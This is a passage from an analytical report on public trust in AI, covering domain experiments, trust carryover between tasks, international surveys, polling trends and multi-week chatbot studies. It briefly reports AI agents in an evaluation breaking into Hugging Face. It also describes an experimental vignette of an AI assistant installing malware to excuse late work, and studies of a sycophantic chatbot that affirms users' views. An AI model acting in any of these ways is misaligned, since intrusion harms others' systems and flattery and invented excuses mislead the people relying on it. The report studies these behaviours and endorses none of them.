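| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Language | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Personal relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 |

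Distrust of AI was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. In a later analysis by sex, the gap in medicine was 0.03 among men but 0.35 among women.

Part of this ranking may come from the choice of texts. The two texts were most alike in medicine, where the gap was smallest. Both described something that might help a patient. In the other two domains, the text without AI described a discovery about people, which readers could trust just by believing it, while the AI text described a product they might have to rely on.

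Nikolova and Angrisani also asked how excited or afraid each text made people feel, how well they understood it and whether the advance could benefit humanity. Statistically, these answers account for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in relationships and 46% in language. Excitement mattered most in medicine, expected benefit in relationships and fear in language. But people gave these answers together with their trust ratings, so their trust could have shaped the answers instead. For example, someone who distrusts companion chatbots may therefore deny that they could benefit anyone.

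The experiments in Colombia, Italy and the United States have weaknesses, but in all of them people were most reluctant to trust AI with personal matters. The stakes alone do not explain this, because a wrong diagnosis is usually worse than a bad date. People may think that AI lacks the understanding that personal matters require, or they may simply want a human involved. These experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because participants only imagined using the AI or read about it.

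### One assistant in three tasks

Biswas and colleagues studied carryover directly, in the same experiment that measured how firmly people hold their beliefs about an AI. They had 240 American adults work with one simulated assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatically correct, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

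Each task had ten rounds, with 7,200 rounds in total across all participants, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and they could earn a bonus for good performance. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had answered themselves, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. They also estimated this chance before each new task, when they had not yet seen the assistant do it.

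People carried some of their belief from one task into the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher than another person's, on a scale from 0 to 100, started the next task with a belief about 3 points higher.

General attitudes toward AI could explain this even if no beliefs moved from one task to the next. Suppose Anna expects AI to be right about 80% of the time at any task, while Ben expects 50%. Anna will expect higher accuracy than Ben at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if neither of them carries anything over. General attitudes did matter in this experiment, as people's prior beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

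The researchers' main analysis partly accounts for such differences between people, and their appendix reports several alternative analyses. The table shows what each implies for a 10-point difference in the previous task.

| What differs by 10 points in the previous task | Difference in the next prior belief |
|---|---|
| Final belief, with no allowance for differences between people | 4.3 points |
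| Final belief, main analysis | 3.0 points |
| Final belief, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points, not significant |
| The assistant's actual accuracy | 0.9 points |

Comparing each person with themselves removes all stable differences in optimism, and almost no carryover remains. But this method probably underestimates carryover. It relates the change in someone's final belief between the first and second tasks to the change in their prior between the second and third. A person who happens to start the second task with high hopes will tend to end it with high hopes too. This makes the change in priors smaller and the change in final beliefs larger, which can hide a real effect.

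The assistant's actual accuracy gives cleaner evidence, because the order of tasks did not depend on people's optimism. Those who came from the picture task, where the assistant was 90% accurate, started the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than those who came from the grammar task, where it was 30% accurate. So there was some carryover, but it was small relative to the 60-point gap in accuracy.

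The assistant always did worst on grammar and best on pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its accuracy from the effect of the task. Grammar was also an odd test of a weak assistant because the only possible answers were "correct" and "incorrect". An assistant that is right 30% of the time on such a task does worse than a coin toss, so participants may have concluded that it was broken.

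### Whether a rational user would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would reset their trust completely between unrelated tasks, so they treat any carryover as a bias. That assumption holds only if an AI's ability in one task provides no information about its ability in another.

Suppose that AI systems differ in how good they are at two tasks, by about as much in each, and that a user knows how accurate they typically are. In the simplest model, the user should expect an accuracy in the new task of

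$$b_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \rho\,(b_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Here b_old is what the user has come to believe about this system's accuracy in the old task, and the two μ are the typical accuracies of AI systems in the old and new tasks. The correlation ρ measures how strongly systems that do better than others at the old task also tend to do better at the new one. The table shows what a user should expect if AI systems typically get 60% right in both tasks.

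| Correlation between the two abilities | Expected accuracy if the old task suggested 30% | Expected accuracy if it suggested 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 84% |

A complete reset is rational only in the top row, where the correlation is zero. A user who thinks the correlation is 0.3 should carry over 3 points out of every 10, which is the amount found in the main analysis. A correlation of zero would be surprising for language models, because newer, larger models are usually better than older, smaller ones at grammar, planning and interpreting pictures. The evidence therefore does not show that users carry over too much. To test that, researchers would have to measure how strongly the abilities of real AI systems are correlated and compare this with how much people carry over.

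Carryover misled people in this experiment because accuracy always changed between tasks. After the 90% task, it was 30% or 60% on the next one, and after the 30% task, it was 60% or 90%. Someone who knew the design should have become more pessimistic after a good experience, but participants did not know it, and an everyday user would have no reason to expect an assistant's accuracy to follow this pattern.

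### Slow learning and the decision to delegate

Carryover matters more if people are slow to correct a wrong expectation. Within each task, participants changed their beliefs only about half as much as the Beta-Binomial model predicted from the tally of successes and failures. The observed change was 0.52 of the predicted change when Biswas and colleagues used only the most consistent replies about how firm people's beliefs were, and 0.47 when they used a looser standard of consistency.

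Some of this apparent slowness may come from the measurement. The model's predictions rely on what people said they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. People answer such hypothetical questions imprecisely, and random errors in a predictor make its estimated effect smaller. If half the variation in the predicted changes were noise, someone who updated fully would appear to update at half the proper rate. The researchers also ran the analysis with people whose replies were unusable, assigning them default values for firmness, and got estimates of 0.47 to 0.49. Excluding those people therefore does not explain the slowness, but noise in the remaining replies still might.

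Participants' beliefs about the assistant also predicted whether they let it answer. When their belief was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were about 20% higher. Among people with the same belief about the assistant, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

The task also made a large difference. At the same level of belief in the assistant's accuracy, the odds of delegating were about 2.2 times as high for travel planning as for grammar, and 3.2 times as high for questions about pictures. The gap between pictures and grammar was as large as the effect of a 65-point difference in belief. These figures do not adjust for self-confidence, and many people probably felt able to judge a sentence themselves. Planning a trip is also more work, so people may have delegated it to save effort.

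Carryover should therefore have little effect on behaviour at the start of a new task. If someone's belief is 10 points higher at the end of one task, their prior for the next should be about 3 points higher. For a person who would otherwise delegate half the time, that raises the chance of delegating to about 51%. Carryover could matter more when people never see the correct answer, because they then have no feedback to correct their first expectation.

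### When one AI's failure counts against others

People can also carry beliefs from one system to another. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) gave participants several tasks with different, unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others. This seemed to be partly because people lost confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

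Carryover between unrelated algorithms is harder to justify than carryover within a single assistant. Unrelated algorithms may have different developers, data and methods, so their abilities could be almost uncorrelated. Distrust did not spread between controllers in the simulated plants that Lee and See describe, but operators there could watch each controller do its job. People who know only that something is an algorithm have little else on which to base their trust.

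Distrust after a mistake may also spread more easily between AI systems than between people. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AI systems with similar duties more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

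Manoli and colleagues tested whether one assistant's immoral behaviour similarly changes what people expect of others of its kind. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

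| Who or what participants rated | After normal behaviour | After misconduct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

Misconduct damaged the reputation of both groups. The increases of 1.19 and 0.82 did not differ significantly, and Manoli and colleagues conclude that the effect spread about equally. As a share of the culprit's own increase, however, the group's increase was about twice as large for chatbots (63%) as for humans (31%).

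In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated both AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans when Ezal was human. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

It may be fair, though. Everyone has known hundreds of people, so a story about another bad person should hardly change their opinion of humanity. Most people have far less experience with AI, and in the tally model a new observation counts for more when there are few earlier ones. Many AI products also run on the same underlying model, so misconduct by one can be evidence about another. To show a double standard, an experiment would have to compare groups that are equally varied and that people know equally well.

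The experiments by Manoli and colleagues also measured moral judgements rather than trust or use. Smith and colleagues did ask about trust. In their experiment, warnings lowered opinions of the manipulative agent much more than opinions of AI assistants in general fell.

People do not seem to lose trust in an AI when its human colleague makes mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot, and combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advising with 157 people. In both experiments, the human expert either made mistakes or did not, and worked alone or with an AI that was always right. Mistakes lowered trust in the expert in both domains but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. This is a weak test, because the AI had helped to correct the mistakes and people had little reason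 to blame it.

The way the AI became involved had different effects in the two domains. People in the medical experiment rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 on average when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician had to ask the AI for help and 4.6 when there was no AI. In advising, the three averages were all between 5.7 and 5.9. But participants in the advising experiment used an interactive program instead of watching a video, so the domain may not explain the difference.

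### How trust can differ by task and still carry over

People's trust in AI differs between domains but also carries over from one to another, which may seem contradictory. If people judge AI separately in each domain, a bad experience in one should not affect their trust in another, and if they have a single overall opinion of an AI, they should trust it equally everywhere.

Trust can carry over from one task to another and still differ between them, because what people expect in a new task depends partly on how good they think AI typically is at such tasks and partly on their experience with this system elsewhere. Suppose Anna thinks that AI assistants typically give good answers to 85% of factual questions and 40% of questions about relationships, and that the correlation between these abilities is 0.3. If she then finds that her own assistant gets only 70% of factual questions right,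 she should expect good relationship advice from it 35.5% of the time. The bad experience lowers her expectations in both domains, but she still trusts the assistant much more with facts.

The Italian ratings are consistent with this. Trust varied by domain, but people with a more positive attitude towards AI also gave higher ratings overall. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, the domain made little difference to initial expectations, which differed by less than 3 points between grammar, travel and pictures after the analysis adjusted for people's previous beliefs. All three tasks had answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong, so people may have seen them as the same kind of work. None of these experiments moved people between factual and personal questions with the same AI, so it remains unclear whether carryover weakens as tasks become less alike.

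Trust can also seem to depend on the task because tasks differ in risk. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In a test environment, they had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. They trusted it least with the email (3.10 out of 5), which was also the task where they most wanted to approve its actions beforehand (4.65). The assignment check did not produce similarly low trust or a similarly strong wish for approval, although the researchers considered its stakes higher.

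Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students adjusted their trust to each task rather than trusting the agent equally in all of them. They think the email stood out because the agent could not take it back and someone else would see it. This is plausible, but only the email task had both features, and it was also the only one in which the agent wrote to another person in the student's name. In the assignment check, the agent only gave advice, and the student could look at the files before submitting anything.

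These results are compatible with carryover, because average ratings for each task do not show whether a student's experience in one task affected the next. Students may also have thought the agent equally able in both tasks but wanted to check the email before it was sent because a mistake would be harder to undo, which fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and perceived risk. They disliked it when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as successful. A good record in other tasks may therefore improve a user's opinion of an agent's ability without making the user willing to let it send an email unchecked.

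## Surveys of trust across uses, countries and years

Experiments that compare domains mostly involve a few hundred people in one country. With surveys, researchers can ask thousands of people in dozens of countries the same questions and repeat them years later, but surveys record only what people say. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. A University of Melbourne team ran the survey, and the consulting firm KPMG helped fund it.

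### Trust in AI for different uses

The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about healthcare AI, generative AI, AI for managing staff or AI systems in general. Everyone first read a short description of their assigned kind of AI. The table shows how many were at least somewhat willing to trust it and how many said they had experience with it.

| Kind of AI | Willing to trust it | Had experience with it |
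|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 52% | 18% |
| AI systems in general | 45% | 59% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 50% |
| AI for managing staff | 42% | 21% |

People trusted healthcare AI most in 42 of the 47 countries. The survey randomly assigned respondents to answer about different kinds of AI, so the result does not come from asking different sorts of people. But the difference is small. On the seven-point scale behind these percentages, healthcare AI averaged 4.3 and the other kinds averaged 3.9 to 4.0. National averages varied more, from 3.2 to 5.3.

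Gillespie and colleagues think people trusted healthcare AI most because better diagnoses benefit them directly and because most people trust doctors. The survey's descriptions may also have helped, since participants read that healthcare AI serves to "improve the diagnosis of disease", whereas AI for managing staff predicts, among other things, who is likely to quit. The trust score also combines willingness to rely on an AI's output with willingness to share information with it. For healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information but only 48% to rely on the output, perhaps because people are used to telling doctors about themselves. Fewer than one in five had any experience with healthcare AI, so most were rating something they had only read or heard about.

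Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and also concluded that opinions depend on the sector and on how a system performs.

Across all four kinds of AI, 65% of people agreed that the systems were accurate and helpful (performance trust), but only 52% agreed that they were safe and ethical (moral trust). Overall, 58% considered the systems trustworthy, but 46% were willing to trust them, which fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trustworthiness and trust.

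### Two rankings of countries

The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland and 28% in Japan to 76% in India and 79% in Nigeria. It averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

The systematic review that Everett and colleagues cite gives a different kind of ranking, based on the results of over 500 separate studies converted to a common scale from 0 to 100. Its national averages range from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Trust is low in Germany and Japan in both the review and the global survey. But Spain, which comes last in the review, is among the most trusting advanced economies in the survey. Its average there is the same as that of Singapore, which is one of the more trusting countries in the review.

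The review's national averages mix studies of chatbots, robots, cars and medical software, so a country's score depends partly on which of these its researchers studied. The review found only 8 studies from Spain and 12 from Malaysia, compared with 146 from the United States. The global survey is a better guide to differences between countries because respondents everywhere answered the same questions, but its figures still need careful interpretation.

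### Why national averages can mislead

People may have different technologies in mind when they answer survey questions about AI. For Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 5,119 Americans named the first technology that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). If answers vary this much within one country, they probably vary between countries too. Gillespie and colleagues reduced this problem by describing each kind of AI, but people can still interpret "AI systems in general" in many ways.

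Answering habits also differ. In some countries, people may avoid the ends of a scale or tend to choose high answers. Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally, but those in the second habitually answer half a point higher. If answers in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 50% of people in the first count as willing to trust AI, about 63% in the second will. A habit that adds 13 percentage points could account for much of the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

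However, a general habit of choosing high answers should also have raised reported worry, which was lower in emerging economies. In those countries, 82% of people felt optimistic about AI and 56% felt worried, compared with 61% and 64% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies may still tend to sound positive, but simple differences in how people use a scale do not explain the whole gap.

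A third problem is that the score Gillespie and colleagues use may lack measurement invariance, the property that people with the same level of trust give the same answers whichever country they live in. The score includes willingness to share information, and someone in a country with a history of state surveillance might refuse to share data with any computer system. That person would get a low score even if they had full confidence in what an AI told them. Professional translators checked the questions by translating them back into English, but a correct translation does not solve this problem.

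The samples differ too. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 35% in Finland. Online samples in emerging economies also tend to be younger, more urban and better off than the population, and in this survey people who were younger, had a degree or earned more tended to trust AI more. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern of differences between countries after adjusting for age and education, which is reassuring, but the adjustment can't show what people without internet access think.

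Experiments give some reason to doubt that the gaps between countries are as large as they look. Everett and colleagues cite one in which Americans and Indians trusted an algorithm about equally, though for different reasons, whereas India scored 35 points higher than the United States in the survey. In the games played by Americans and Japanese, similar shares of each group expected the AI to cooperate. These experiments used particular systems and tasks, so they do not refute the survey, but they suggest that a country's average trust in "AI" is a poor guide to how people there would treat a given agent.

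### Changes since 2021

Gillespie and colleagues had asked people in 17 of the countries some of the same questions in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, the share willing to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered them trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most of all in Japan, where it went from 43% to 21%.

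The survey's two measurements are too few to show whether trust fell steadily or all at once. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

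| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Among adults overall, nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The changes since then are too small to distinguish from chance. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest poll, which implies a margin of about 2.5 points for the difference between two polls of that size.

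Average concern has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Concern is also different from distrust. A graduate who fears that AI will take entry-level jobs may be worried because it works well. In the same 2026 poll, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%.

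What people mean by "AI" has probably changed over these years too. In 2024, 28% of Americans had heard a lot about chatbots, and by February 2026, 44% had. Someone could go from trusting AI in 2022 to distrusting it now because they used to think of film recommendations and now think of a chatbot that invents references, without having changed their mind about either.

### Fresh samples and panels

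Most of these surveys cannot show whether individuals' trust is stable. Gillespie and colleagues drew separate samples in 2022 and 2024, so they cannot track changes in any one person's answers. Pew uses a standing panel whose members answer many surveys over time, but McClain and Park report only the total for each year, which doesn't show how individual members' answers changed.

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52%. As few as 2% of people could have changed their answer, or almost everyone could have, with nearly equal numbers moving in each direction. The true share is surely closer to 2%, but the totals don't show how close. Comparing age groups doesn't solve this problem, because their members change too. Someone who was 48 in 2024, for example, had moved to the next group by 2026.

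Large shifts within political parties can also leave the overall figure fairly steady. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked whether people were confident that the US government would regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose only from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026, but it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. The White House passed from Democratic to Republican control between the two surveys, so people were probably judging the government more than the technology.

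To measure stability, researchers would have to publish how the same people answered each time. They would also have to allow for careless or hesitant answers, since someone who picks "more concerned" one year and "both equally" the next may have been unsure which to choose, without having changed their view.

### Polls before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in could have reduced public trust in AI agents, but no published poll isolates its effect.

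The closest comparison is between two polls about the speed of AI development. In February, about two-thirds of the Americans polled by Gottfried and colleagues thought AI was advancing too fast. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. These figures suggest that the break-in made no difference, but the polls were run by different organisations with different samples and wording, which could hide a change of several points in either direction. Someone can also think that AI is developing too fast without trusting it any less.

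Differences in question wording could explain the large rise in negative views of AI that another comparison seems to show. In February, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority had a negative view. The February question was about the future and let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, which about three in ten did. More people will give a negative answer when they have to choose a side, even if nobody has changed their mind.

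Polls taken only after the break-in show even less about its effect. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they may well have wanted the same in June. The break-in might also have changed opinions of OpenAI more than of AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the companies that make AI even less than AI itself.

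Pew's poll of 22–28 June would be a good baseline. If Pew asked the same people the same question again, researchers could compare those who had heard about the break-in with those who had not. That comparison would still not isolate the effect of the break-in, since people who follow AI news would also have heard about other events in the meantime.

### Falling trust and growing use

Use of AI grew in the 17 countries while trust fell. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, and the share who used it at work themselves rose from 54% to 67%. These increases are approximate because the researchers slightly changed the wording of both questions. In the United States, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026, up from 34% the year before, though the wording of that question also changed.

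Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience made people more aware of AI's limitations and therefore more cautious. This is plausible, but in their data people who used AI more often also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Both could be true if people who trust AI are the first to use it and then become somewhat less trusting as they find its faults. News coverage could also have lowered trust among both users and non-users. To test these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using AI.

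Many people use AI without being willing to trust it. In the global survey, 66% of people used AI tools at least every few months, but only 44% of those asked about generative AI were willing to trust it. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so about 66% of that group should have been users too. This means at least 22% of people used AI tools but were undecided about trusting generative AI or unwilling to trust it.

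People can use AI without trusting it much. Someone can ask a chatbot to shorten an email, read the result and lose nothing if it is bad. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about four in ten Americans use chatbots to search for information, but only one in ten use them for emotional support. Yet in the global survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. As in the experiments on advice, people's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

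Avoiding AI also does not necessarily show distrust. About half of American adults never use chatbots, and six in ten of them call lack of interest a major reason, more than say the same of worries about privacy or accuracy. Concern has grown fastest among the youngest adults, yet 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

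## Studies that follow users for weeks or months

Few researchers have followed the same people's trust in AI over days, weeks or months. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they cannot show whether their effects persist (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*).

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, review the studies that do exist. These mostly come from psychology and human-computer interaction, and they look at loneliness, dependence and relationships more than at trust. Four recent experiments provide most of the evidence that bears on trust:

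- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots used a summary of earlier conversations, some used the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and some knew nothing about the person. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five sessions.
- For three weeks, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views (a sycophantic AI), stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no conversations.
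- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. By adding or subtracting a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1, the researchers made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking.
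- In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai chat once a week for four weeks with a generic chatbot.

### What repeated measurement adds

Repeated measurement can show when an effect appears. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants rated each week how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and stayed about the same for three weeks. If it had grown slowly, one might expect a larger effect after a year. The abstract describes people as having "become" nearly as likely to ask the AI as to ask those close to them, which suggests a gradual change, but the weekly answers do not show one.

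Repeated measurement can also reveal changes that every group shares. Akbulut and colleagues found that ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over the five days, whether or not it personalised its replies. Comparing only the final ratings would have shown no difference between the groups and would not have revealed the rise.

### Dropout, novelty, updates and regression to the mean

Dropout can create a trend in average trust even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 people rate their trust in an AI at 5 and another 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If the 20 leave, the average rises to 5. About 10% of participants dropped out between the first and last sessions of the five-day experiment, 11% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 16% of those with an AI in the sycophancy experiment and 24% among the companion users. Dropout did not differ significantly between the AI groups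 in the five-day and sycophancy experiments. This makes it less likely to distort comparisons between those groups, but the people who stayed may still have liked the AI more than those who left.

Researchers also pay people to stay in these studies. Participants in the sycophancy experiment earned a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so even someone who had lost confidence in the AI had a reason to keep talking to it. Mitchell and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that those willing to take part may not be typical users.

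Novelty can also distort results. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that excitement about a new tool, or simply believing that it works, can skew people's first impressions. In the first conversation of the four-week trial, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen slightly and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. A one-day experiment would have found a difference almost three times as large as the one that lasted.

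Developers may also update an AI during a study, so people end up rating a different system. Experimenters can prevent this by using one fixed version, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A fixed version makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the updates that users of real products often have to cope with.

Regression to the mean is the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A rating reflects a person's lasting opinion but also chance influences, such as their mood that day. If the average rating m stays the same and the correlation between two measurements is r, someone who first gave a rating of x will on average give a second rating of

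$$m + r\,(x - m)$$

If trust ratings average 4.5 in two successive surveys and the correlation between the surveys is 0.6, people who rated their trust at 2 in the first will average 3 in the second. A researcher who followed only the most distrustful users could mistake this for growing trust.

The same effect could explain one result from the five-day experiment. Among people who started with the same level of comfort, comfort with asking a friend for advice ended 0.62 points below comfort with asking a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that most participants had become less comfortable asking other people. But suppose average comfort was 5.5 for chatbots and 4.1 for friends throughout. Using the study's coefficient of 0.55 in place of r, we would expect someone who rated both at 5 before the study to rate chatbots at 5.2 and friends at 4.6 afterwards. That is almost exactly the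 reported gap, although neither average has changed. The gap alone does not show that talking to the chatbot made people less comfortable asking their friends.

### Judgements of competence

In the five-day experiment, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or nearly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Ratings of the appropriateness of its replies stayed level, so people were not simply rating everything higher. Each day had its own topic, such as the foundations of a good relationship or how to set boundaries. If everyone discussed the topics in the same order, some of the rise could be because later topics suited the chatbot better.

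Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, stated willingness was 0.34 points lower with the chatbot that would remember conversations and 0.39 points lower with the one that used the questionnaire. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Akbulut and colleagues write that the questionnaire group caught up over time, but at the rates they report, about half of its gap remained on the fifth day.

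The longer experiments found no similar rise. In the four-week trial, people rated relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models as about equally helpful, and the difference between them did not change significantly over the month. Helpfulness ratings for conversations about personal matters fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those about politics, which adds up to about 5 points out of 100 over the month. In the three-week sycophancy experiment, people found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one and were more inclined to act on its advice, but of the ratings they gave after each session, only feeling understood rose over time.

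In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over a longer period, about six months. The table shows average ratings on eight-point scales.

| | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36 people) | Third survey (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is reliable | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
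| Data are safe with AI | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

People seemed to find AI more reliable but to worry more about their data. Averaging the two ratings would have hidden this, since the average moved only from 5.0 to 5.25 to 4.9. But some people left between surveys and others joined, so the figures do not come from one fixed group. If the surveys are treated as separate samples, the 0.8-point rise in reliability has a margin of error of about 0.8, and the 1.0-point fall in data safety has a margin of about 1.2. The researchers did no significance tests and describe the study as a pilot.

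Between the first group and the third, the share of students also rose from 43% to 61%, and the share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Reliability ratings may therefore have risen because experience made people more confident, or because less keen users did not take part again.

Using an AI at work may also build trust in it, even when people see its faults. De Jong describes a field study in which Kahr and colleagues found that logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising that it was imperfect. Their trust depended on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance.

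### Emotional trust

Researchers who study relationships often separate cognitive trust, which is confidence in someone's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is the feeling that the person cares. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots* (Ning, 2025) measured both in 40 people who had three conversations with a small robot called Navel. In each conversation, the participant talked about a personal concern, drew a symbolic card and reflected on it with the robot.

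Average affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust rose from 4.36 to 4.48. Only the rise in affective trust was statistically significant. However, the two rises differ by only 0.23 points, which could easily happen by chance in a study of 40 people, so the results don't establish that the two kinds of trust developed differently. The whole study also took only 30 to 45 minutes, so it provides little evidence about relationships that last for weeks.

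Participants also said how certain they were of each rating. They became clearly more certain about their cognitive trust (d = 0.64), although its level hardly changed. In the tally model of trust, evidence that confirms a belief likewise makes people more certain of it while hardly changing the belief itself.

The longer experiments had conflicting results on whether people feel better understood by an AI over time. In the sycophancy experiment, this feeling grew with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and somewhat faster with the sycophantic one. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of perceived understanding fell by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and fell fastest with the relationship-seeking models. The trial's measure combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI and thinking that it was aware of one's thoughts, which may explain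 some of the difference. About half of the trial's participants also discussed politics, whereas everyone in the sycophancy experiment chose from a list of personal topics.

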